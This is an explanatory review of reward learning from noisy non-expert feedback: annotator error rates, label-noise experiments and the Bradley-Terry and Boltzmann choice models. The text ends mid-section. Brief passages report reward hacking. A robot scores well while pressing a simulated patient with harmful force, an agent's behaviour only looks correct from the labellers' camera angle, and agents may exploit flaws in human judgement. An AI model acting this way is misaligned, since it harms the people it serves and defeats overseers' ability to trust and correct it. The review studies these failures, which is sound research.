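# Learning reward functions from noisy feedback and explanations by non-experts

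## What does it mean to learn a goal from people who are not experts?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number after each step, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that produces a higher total. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns these numbers to states, actions or whole stretches of behaviour, with higher numbers for better ones. In the textbook setting, an engineer writes this rule by hand. In reward learning, people rate, compare, demonstrate or describe behaviour, and an algorithm uses their input to estimate the rule they have in mind. That estimate is a *reward model*. Many of these people are *non-experts*, meaning that they have no training in machine learning, such as the owner of a new household robot or a paid annotator who compares chatbot answers. Some also lack skill at the task itself.

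### Why learn a reward at all

Writing the reward function by hand would be simpler than learning it, but even specialists make mistakes when they do. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed teams that had published papers on self-driving cars. All eight teams that described how they chose their rewards had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards and found that they fitted the rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. The experts also judged each action separately, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward. A small bonus for every second spent near the table looks sensible at each step, but over a long run it can add up to more than the bonus for delivering the cup.

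Language models now write reward functions, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that these typically far surpass human-written ones. They can still miss part of what people want. *RDA* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that had to deliver a package. The robot reached the box but did not complete the delivery under a human-written reward, and it threw the package under a language model's reward. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes a more harmful case, in which a robot trained to scratch a simulated patient's itch scored highly on the benchmark's own reward function even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

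*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) concludes that a machine should treat even a written reward as evidence about the goal, not as the goal itself. A designer writes a reward that works in the situations they have in mind, but in a new situation the same formula may produce something they never wanted. Much of the later work builds on this conclusion. On this view, a formula has no special standing, and a rating or a spoken remark can count as evidence too.

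Learning from non-experts is appealing because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define. It is disputed whether this stops agents from exploiting flaws in their reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues note the worry in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, much as it exploits gaps in a reward formula.

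### From a person's answer to a trained machine

A robot carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. Robotics researchers have used versions of this scene for years. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), for example, a robot arm had to learn not to pass above a laptop. A simplified version with two paths can illustrate most of the theory.

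A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm, the cup and the laptop. An *action* is one move. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of behaviour, such as one trip across the table. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state, and is the final product of training. A *feature* is a measurable property of behaviour. The two features that matter here are the time a trip takes and whether the cup passes over the laptop (1 if it does, 0 if not).

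The simplest kind of reward function is linear:

R = w · φ

Here φ is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. We multiply each feature value by its weight and add the results. Suppose path A runs over the laptop and takes three time units, while path B goes around it and takes four. There are two hypotheses about what the owner wants.

- **H1:** the weights are −1 for time and −2 for the laptop. Path A scores −3 − 2 = −5 and path B scores −4, so B is better by 1.
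- **H2:** the weight for time is still −1, but the laptop weight is 0. Path A scores −3 and path B −4, so A is better by 1.

The robot cannot look up w, so it holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis. Suppose both hypotheses start at one half, and the owner watches the two paths and says that B was better. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that answer under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the *posterior belief*. If owners never made mistakes, H1 would now have probability one. Because they do make mistakes, the robot needs a *human model*, an assumption about how likely a person is to give each response if a given reward function is the true one. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a correct answer becomes more likely as the difference in reward between the two options grows.

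Kaufmann and colleagues describe the pipeline as two phases that repeat. In the reward-learning phase, the system asks a person about some behaviour, stores the answer as a label, and fits the reward model to all the labels so far. In the training phase, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy using rewards from the reward model. The improved policy then produces new behaviour to ask about. The person is deliberately left out of most of this process because nobody could score every move, and people are poor at giving consistent numerical scores.

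Language models are trained in much the same way. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Unlike the coffee robot's two named weights, which anyone can inspect, the reward model for a chatbot is usually a large neural network, with no entry marked "laptop" to read or correct.

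Mistakes in the labels can affect the learned reward function and, through it, the robot's behavior. If H1 is true and the learner settles on H2, the robot will carry coffee over the laptop on every trip and lose 1 unit of true reward each time. This loss is the *regret*.

### What a teacher can give

People can teach the coffee robot in at least five ways.

| Kind of input | Example | What it refers to |
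|---|---|---|
| Rating | "Two out of five," after the robot takes path A | One trajectory |
| Comparison | "B was better than A" | Two trajectories |
| Demonstration | The owner guides the arm along path B | A trajectory the owner produced |
| Instruction | "You should have turned left there" | One action in one state |
| Explanation | "Keep drinks away from electronics" | No particular state or trajectory |

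*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts human feedback partly by what the teacher is trying to do. In *evaluative* feedback, such as ratings and comparisons, the teacher judges what the learner did. In *instructive* feedback, such as instructions and demonstrations, the teacher tells or shows the learner what it should do. In *descriptive* feedback, the teacher says which features are good or bad, as in "passing over the laptop is bad".

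A comparison is easy to give but carries little information. "B was better" favours H1 over H2, but it cannot distinguish a laptop weight of −2 from one of −20. It also does not show which difference between the paths the owner had in mind. If path A also ran close to the window, the learner may penalise paths near windows. Kaufmann and colleagues list this confusion among the known weaknesses of comparisons. A demonstration carries more information, if the person can perform the task.

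### What a non-expert may lack

The word "non-expert" lumps together several shortcomings that call for different remedies.

One kind of expertise people may lack is knowledge of machine learning, without which they do not know what form of input the algorithm needs. *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the video game Super Mario Brothers. A player will readily say "jump on the enemy", but not how many frames to hold the jump key, at what distance and at what speed. Even if the player is superb at the game, the system's designers have to translate this advice into a form the algorithm can use.

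Non-experts may also lack skill in the task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee by demonstration. It is hard to hold the cup upright, avoid collisions and keep clear of the laptop all at once, so the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations. In their model, each feature's weight is multiplied by a number for how much care the teacher took over that feature, and only the product affects the demonstrations. A product near zero can mean that the teacher does not mind how close the cup gets to the laptop, or that the teacher minds but could not attend to it, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not show which is true.

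Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. They told all the participants beforehand which four features mattered. When the robot named the neglected feature before asking for new demonstrations, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward got slightly worse when the robot asked without guidance (by 0.018) or first showed its current behaviour (by 0.016). These effects are small and depend partly on a learning rule that applied the new demonstrations mainly to the named feature, and the participants had moderate experience with robots. Still, the participants knew the goal, and their unguided demonstrations did not convey it.

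Third, non-experts may lack a full view of what the machine did, and expertise may not help with this at all. Kaufmann and colleagues recall a 2017 case in which an agent learned behaviour that looked right only from the labellers' camera angle. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the paper's own authors judged whether a robot had completed its task. Their judgements followed the benchmark scores closely on Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78), but only loosely on assistive-care tasks (0.36), where success depends on things like contact force that a video does not show. Training the raters would do little to fix this, but showing them the force readings might help.

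### Slips, biases and honest disagreement

Suppose a hundred people compare the two paths and thirty choose A. This could have happened in at least three ways, and the count alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Perhaps thirty people who prefer B pressed the wrong button. Such *random errors* have no consistent direction, so they average out, and the majority for B becomes more reliable with more answers.

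Or perhaps thirty people watched a recording in which the robot's arm hid the laptop, and judged by speed alone. This is *systematic bias*, in which the mistakes all go in the same direction. If everyone had watched that recording, nearly all would have chosen A, and ten thousand more answers would only have made the learner more certain of H2. Kaufmann and colleagues report a similar bias in feedback on language models, where annotators tend to favour assertive answers over accurate ones because accuracy is hard to check without outside help.

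Alternatively, the thirty may have made no mistake. If they use cups with lids, or own laptops they would not miss, H2 is true of them. A learner that averages the two groups' weights then gets −1.4 for the laptop, which is accurate for nobody, and sends the robot along path B for everyone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case with chatbots, in which one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that treats disagreement between annotators as a sign of ambiguity or differing values, instead of following the standard practice of pooling it into a single score.

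These three are difficult to tell apart in real data. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agreement of about 73 per cent between labellers in one language-model project, which is compatible with any mixture of the three. As a rule of thumb, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes discarding labels that contradict each other logically, but keeping the variation when two annotators agree on which answer is better and differ only on whether the worse answer is "normal" or "bad". This catches some slips but not a bias that everyone shares, because a shared bias produces consistent labels.

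Asking the same person the same question twice helps catch slips and answers from people who had no real opinion. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that this misses. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each gives the same answers week after week. They appear to disagree about which reply is better, but they are answering different questions, so the sensible response is to rewrite the question.

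### Remarks that name no situation

Standard methods badly handle the difference between the last two rows of the table. "You should have turned left there" is a *state-specific* remark, because "there" refers to a particular moment. The learner can look up the state at that moment and record that turning left was better than what the robot did. "Keep drinks away from electronics" is a *state-independent explanation*, which says in general what to do or what matters without specifying the situations in which it applies.

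Krening and colleagues judge that much of what non-experts say when they teach is general. Their example is "Mario should jump on enemies", which a child would understand but most learning algorithms of the time could not use. Such advice can be phrased as an order ("jump on enemies") or a description ("electronics are fragile"), but neither example names a state.

General remarks are hard to use because they lack the kind of target that most existing methods need. Metz and colleagues define a piece of processed feedback as a target paired with a value. In most existing methods the target is a state with an action, a segment of behaviour or a whole episode, and the reward model learns to reproduce the values. Metz and colleagues also allow for feedback "not directed at particular states", such as telling a household robot that shirts go straight on the coathanger, so the limitation is in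 the usual algorithms and not in the concept of feedback.

Forcing the remark into the usual form gives poor results. A simple program might classify its tone as negative and attach a −1 to whatever the robot was doing when the owner spoke, even if the robot was doing nothing. Applying the advice in every state also works poorly, since Mario would then jump whenever an enemy appeared, however far away. Krening and colleagues avoid this by tying the advice to a type of object and having the agent learn from experience where it holds.

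In the linear picture, the remark "Keep drinks away from electronics" bears directly on w, not on any single trajectory. It means that the laptop weight is negative, which favours H1 over H2 before the robot has moved. The remark still applies if someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, whereas "turn left" would now steer the coffee straight over it. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with this kind of change. The person knows that distance from the laptop matters wherever the laptop stands, but a robot that learned the feature with the laptop in one place does not.

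The remark leaves out the size of the weight. With a laptop weight of −0.5, the owner does want drinks kept away from electronics, but path A is still better by 0.5 because the detour lowers the reward more than the risk does. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language only to learn which features matter, and demonstrations to learn how much. In its leading example, the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and the system extends the warning to all electronics, which is probably what the owner meant. But a coffee machine is also electronic, so a robot that followed the general rule literally could never fill the cup.

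## How often, and in what ways, are people's judgements wrong?

Researchers can't directly observe a person's reward function, so every measured error rate depends on what they compared the person's judgements with. They have used the same person's earlier answer, an expert's answer, a hand-written reward and a trained model's prediction. Any of these can also be wrong, and the resulting error rates range from almost zero to more than half.

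### Asking the same person twice

The simplest way to check people's judgements is to ask for them twice, which requires no outside standard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer "much better" (34 of 46) and 59 per cent where they had called it "slightly better" (17 of 29). With so few people, the gap between those two figures could be due to chance.

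A 68 per cent repeat rate implies that 20 per cent of judgements are wrong, not 32 per cent, if each person has a fixed preference and each judgement independently misses it with probability e. Two judgements agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.68 when e is 0.2. Even 20 per cent may be too high, because someone who moved to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch.

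People's numerical ratings are also inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing datasets for cases where one annotator had scored near-identical material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, 20 per cent of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ratings also changed when requests were reworded. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17 per cent of 281 judgements on requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

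Other judgements are very stable. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again much later with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point. But different annotators agreed only weakly about overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Asking the same annotators again would not reveal this disagreement, just as it would not reveal that annotators interpret "helpful" differently.

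### Defending a choice they did not make

Psychologists call people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice *choice blindness*. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in the task that annotators do for language models. Fifty people from an online recruitment platform each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After six of the comparisons, a second screen showed the chosen answer by itself and asked for reasons. After four others, it showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

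Participants pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their switches. One participant had picked an answer that correctly linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the screen then showed the rival answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The experiment did not test whether people's first choices were right, so the 91 per cent figure is not an error rate for their judgements. In 69 of the 200 trials, people's reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen and not the one on the screen, so some of their original preference had survived. Their reasons fitted the switched answer in 42 trials, and in 71 they were too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). Some people may have noticed the switch and been too polite to object, and the second screen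 gave them no other answer to compare. The experiment does show that asking annotators to explain a recorded choice will catch few recording errors.

### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu then measured how wrong labels affect training, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic that records human choices between chatbot answers. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a randomly selected 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the 160,800 training pairs, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

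The standard test of a reward model is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher reward. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of labels were swapped and by 4.5 points when 30 per cent were. The *margin*, the average amount by which the chosen answer scores higher, shrank much faster. It halved when about 16 per cent of labels were swapped in the smaller model and 33 per cent in the larger one.

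An example shows why the two measures differ. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer path B to path A, and a fraction ε of the labels is swapped. The share of records that favour B is then p = (1 − ε) × 0.9 + ε × 0.1. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits this share with a reward difference of ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Labels swapped (ε) | Share of records favouring B | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|
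| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

Option B stays ahead until half the labels are swapped. Accuracy only measures which option is ahead, so it barely changes as the gap between the options shrinks. In practice it falls slightly, because with limited data the reduced differences between close options are hard to distinguish from chance variation. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had already found the same pattern in four datasets, with predicted preferences moving towards 50:50 as the share of swapped labels rose.

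Swapping labels also changed the order in which the model ranked answers. This matters because if every difference had only shrunk in proportion, a system that picks the best of several answers would still pick the same one. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, the model ranked 11 per cent of test pairs differently from the clean model, though some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. Accuracy hardly changed because the new mistakes and new correct rankings nearly cancelled out. Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean model. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were swapped, and disappeared at 50 per cent. The corrupted models still gave their picks higher scores when they had more answers to choose from, but this is no evidence of quality, because adding answers to a list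 never lowers its top score.

The correlation between an answer's length and the reward the models gave it also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent of labels swapped. At 50 per cent, the Pearson correlation fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, reached 0.39. Wu describes this as growing reliance on surface features. A network learns length easily but needs many consistent labels to learn accuracy or tact, so it makes sense that the length signal would outlast the others. That can't explain the result at 50 per cent, where the labels carry no information. The preference for length there probably comes from the network itself, before it has learned anything from people.

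Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu reversed the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins and, in a separate run, on the 30 per cent with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what the model learns. This is a harsh test, however, because it reversed every close pair, whereas a person who could not tell the answers apart would get about half of them right by chance.

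### How many labels in public datasets are suspect?

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched five public datasets for errors with Cleanlab, a tool that flags a label when a model confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
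| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures do not show that people label worse than machines, since one of the human-labelled sets has a lower rate than the machine-labelled set. What the annotators were asked may matter more. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of training pairs, which suggests that the tool judged each answer separately as good or bad. But the annotators only said which of two answers was better. If both were poor, the better one is still labelled "good", and the tool may flag it even though the annotator was right. HelpSteer's annotators rated single answers, so this problem does not arise there.

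Other methods give lower figures for the same data. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) estimates that about 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF are contaminated. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on all the labels disagreed with 25 per cent of them. Wu puts the underlying noise at 10 to 15 per cent, citing 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. Under the repeat-judgement formula above, however, 63 per cent agreement implies an error rate of about 24 per cent for each side. Training methods that correct for flipped labels often need an assumed flip rate, so the difference between 12 and 39 per cent matters in practice.

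There is some evidence that many flagged labels are real mistakes. When the RLTHF team reversed the labels their model flagged, language models trained on the resulting data improved more than those trained on the original labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a similar gain. The RLTHF team still expected the reversals to introduce some new errors. Such a model learns typical preferences, so it may also flag unusual but sincere ones. Like other consistency checks, it misses mistakes that most annotators share.

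### Lay annotators and experts

For general chatbot questions, trained annotators and members of the public rarely contradict each other outright. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) had both groups compare the same 209 pairs of answers and rate one answer in each pair as better than, the same as or worse than the other. The groups gave the same verdict on 70 per cent of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5 per cent. On the rest, only one group saw a difference.

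Lay people and experts disagree more when the task calls for specialist knowledge. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), 94 lay people and two clinically trained raters assessed chatbot replies to people in distress. One thing they looked for was endorsement, where the reply agrees with the distressed person's account of who is to blame. Both trained raters found a form of endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of lay raters found it in only 18 of those. Replies written in the style of a friend contained more endorsement than those in the style of a therapist, yet the lay raters scored the two styles as about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). Training a reward model on those helpfulness scores would therefore do little to discourage endorsement. Thirty cases is a small sample, though, and the trained raters agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement.

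Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three experts with crowdworkers on 200 supportive conversations, using 21 questions such as whether the reply validated the other person's feelings. On weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the median agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. Language models reached 0.60 with the experts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 research papers and also found that crowdworkers agreed less with the original human coders than language models did, averaging 0.20 against 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowdworkers' ratings of summaries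 for coherence, consistency and relevance were much further from experts' ratings than those of two language models were.

Experts are not a perfect standard either. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71 per cent of the time. Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the recipients of the support for nine of their questions, and on six of these the crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the recipients were both being generous. But if the aim is to learn what makes a reply feel supportive to the person who gets it, the experts' ratings aren't obviously more accurate than the crowd's.

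Pooling many judgements helps in some cases but not in others. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce legal work at three levels of quality and asked practising attorneys to compare the results. The attorneys preferred the version meant to be better in only 67 per cent of individual comparisons, but the pooled comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. Most of the attorneys' errors must therefore have cancelled out. Kumar and colleagues, however, found that averaging the crowd's ratings did not close the gap with the experts, as one would expect if the crowd shared a different standard.

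### Five kinds of error

Methods for learning from imperfect people assume different kinds of error, and five of these cover most of the cases above.

| Kind of error | When it happens | In the coffee example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant flips | At the same rate for every question | The owner presses the wrong button one time in twenty |
| Near-tie errors | Mostly when the options are almost equally good | The owner misjudges two routes that differ by a second |
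| Item-dependent errors | On particular questions, even if the options differ greatly | The owner can't see the laptop in one of the videos |
| Shifted scale | When people use the same numbers differently | One owner gives a perfect trip 3 out of 5, another gives it 5 |
| Shared lean | Whenever an irrelevant feature attracts most people | Most owners favour the smoother-looking motion |

Errors on near-ties are supported by the broadest evidence. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs of answers, and in 63 per cent of their disagreements one person called a tie while the other preferred one answer. When both expressed a preference, they agreed well. The comparison of trained annotators with the public shows the same pattern, and the three-day repeat test provides weak evidence for it. Part of this disagreement is not error, since people differ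 in how big a difference must be before they mention it.

Assuming that judgements flip at a constant rate is the easiest way to model error, but the least realistic as a full account. Slips do happen, as when one PRISM annotator gave 47 and later 1 to a reply that just repeated the question. But a single rate is too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones. The experts who judged research reports agreed more about law and regulation (a kappa of 0.50) than about the arts (0.35). Pan and colleagues argue for this reason that the chance of error should depend on the item. Near-ties explain only some of that dependence. Many lay raters miss the difference between a reply that endorses a one-sided story and one that questions it, even though a trained rater sees a large difference.

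Kumar and colleagues provide most of the evidence for shifted scales. Their crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. A shift like this affects ratings but not comparisons, because it raises the ratings of both options equally.

A bias that annotators share is harder to prove, because it must be measured against a standard independent of their judgements. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians, who also rated answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than the safety ratings did. This is only partly a bias, because clarity and completeness are real merits, but it shows that expertise does not guarantee a focus on safety. In the HH-RLHF data, *Preference learning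 in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that single features such as length had little effect by themselves. The main evidence here for a bias towards confident tone is still the preference for assertive answers that Kaufmann and colleagues described.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a different systematic bias in PluriHarms. The less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful than the others did, by 13 points on average. Leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

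The most extreme figures come from robotics. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human comparisons of a simulated robot hand handling a pen against the reward function written for the task. In two datasets, 60 and 55 per cent of the labels contradicted it. Random guesses would contradict it about half the time, so unless the samples were very small, the labellers were consistently judging by something else. They may have misread the motion or cared about something the written reward leaves out.

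## How does a noisy choice become evidence about a reward?

Suppose the coffee robot's owner picks path B on Monday and path A on Tuesday. The second answer is wrong under H1 and the first is wrong under H2, so a robot that assumes perfect answers has to rule out both hypotheses. The robot's model of the human must therefore assign some probability to wrong answers, and the form of that model determines how much each answer changes the robot's belief.

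### From rewards to choice probabilities

The standard model builds on a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option c has a desirability v(c), which is always positive, and the chance that someone chooses it is its share of the total:

P(c) = v(c) / (sum of v over all options)

Rewards can be negative, as they all are in the coffee example, so they can't serve as desirabilities directly. The usual solution is to set v(c) = exp(β × r(c)), which is positive for any reward:

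P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r) over all options)

This is the *Boltzmann model*, in which the *rationality coefficient* β sets how strongly choices follow reward. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that the person picks the best one approaches 1. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

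With only two options, dividing top and bottom by exp(β × r(B)) leaves the Bradley-Terry model:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(B) − r(A))))

Under H1, path B is better by 1, so the owner picks it 73 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 95 per cent if β is 3. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this model to train game-playing agents and simulated robots from non-experts' comparisons of short clips. They liken it to chess ratings, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the canonical basis for language-model reward models. Training adjusts these reward models to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

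Another way to reach the same formula is to suppose that people form a noisy impression of each option and pick the one that seems better. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled comparisons this way in 1927. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives Bradley-Terry as the special case of comparing noisy scores where the noise in the difference between the two scores has a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails.

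In economics, the probabilities can come from differences in taste rather than mistakes. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he started from a population with varied tastes, in which each person picks what suits them and people switch options at different points. The same formula can therefore describe thirty people who pressed the wrong button or thirty who own cups with lids, so a good fit to the data is no evidence that the minority was wrong.

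### Choice under limited effort

The best-known justification for the Boltzmann model is that careful choice takes effort. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) treat a decision as a move away from a default habit. The person maximises

expected reward − (1/β) × (distance from the default)

where the distance is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose H1 is true, β is 1 and the owner's default is to toss a coin. Always picking B would gain 0.5 units of reward over the coin but cost 0.69 units of effort. Picking B 73 per cent of the time gains 0.23 for a cost of 0.11, and no other percentage does better.

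Ortega and Braun's formula multiplies each option's Boltzmann weight by its default probability. Cundy and Filan (2018) point out in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this gives the standard model only if the person starts out indifferent between the options. If an owner habitually clicks the left-hand video, a learner using the standard model will mistake part of that habit for a preference.

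Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a different argument for the Boltzmann model. Suppose the learner knows only how much reward a person loses per choice on average. Many sets of choice probabilities fit that average. The Boltzmann model has the highest entropy of these, so it adds no further assumptions. Each average loss corresponds to a single β. For the two paths under H1, an average loss of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1, and 0.05 to β = 3.

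These arguments make the formula a sensible default, but they are not evidence that people choose this way. Mistakes do cluster when the options are nearly tied, which is such evidence, but this pattern accounts for only some of the errors.

### The problem of near-duplicates

Luce's rule implies the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the ratio between the chances of two options stays the same whatever other options are available. This is implausible when some options are nearly identical. Suppose path A goes over the laptop, path B goes around it, and both are equally good, so each has a 50 per cent chance. Now add two more paths that go around the laptop a centimetre further out than B. The model cuts the chance of A to 25 per cent, although the owner is still choosing between going over the laptop and going around it.

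In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking online participants to choose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A second group saw two extra routes on the right, and 41 per cent of them went left, whereas the Boltzmann model predicted 23 per cent. The paper's alternative model divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes exist, and it predicts 47.5 per cent. The second group had 37 people, enough to reject the Boltzmann figure but too few to confirm the alternative. They also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

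Near-duplicate options can't distort the probabilities in a single comparison between two videos. The flaw matters more when the person chooses from a large set, as in a demonstration.

### One vote, then three

The robot starts with even odds on H1 and H2, and the owner chooses B. If β is 1, that choice has a probability of 0.73 under H1 and 0.27 under H2. Bayes' rule gives

belief in H1 = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

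If β is 3, the same choice raises the belief to 0.95, because a more reliable person's answer is stronger evidence.

Path B has a reward of −4 under both hypotheses, so its reward alone can't distinguish them. The owner's choice of B is still informative because the path they rejected, A, has a reward of −5 under H1 and −3 under H2. A's reward enters the denominator of the probability of choosing B, so that probability differs between the hypotheses.

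Suppose the record contains two votes for B and one for A. Each vote for B multiplies the odds on H1 by exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and 20 when β = 3, and each vote for A divides them by the same number. The vote for A cancels one vote for B, so the belief in H1 is again 0.73 or 0.95, regardless of the order of the votes.

The cancellation is exact only because the two hypotheses have gaps of the same size, 1, in opposite directions. If the laptop weight can take any value, the mixed votes are most probable when the model predicts B two times in three, which at a β of 1 means a laptop weight of −1.69.

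Three votes for B would have no best-fitting weight, because a stronger laptop weight always makes them more probable, so the fitted weight grows without limit. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, prove a similar result for reward models trained on graded answers such as "slightly better". If a model can order all the training examples correctly, its best fit is unbounded unless the training also penalises large values. In a Bayesian learner, a starting belief that favours moderate weights also keeps the fitted weight finite.

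### Mistakes that ignore the size of the gap

The *constant-flip model* assumes that the person always knows which option is better, but the label is wrong with a fixed probability ε. If ε is 0.2, a vote for B has a probability of 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H2. After one vote for B, the odds on H1 are 4 to 1, a belief of 0.80. The mixed record of two Bs and one A gives the same result.

Unlike Bradley-Terry, this model gives the same odds no matter how close the options are. The table shows the odds after one vote for B, when B is better by the stated gap under H1 and worse by the same gap under H2.

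| Gap in reward | Bradley-Terry, β = 1 | Constant flips, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

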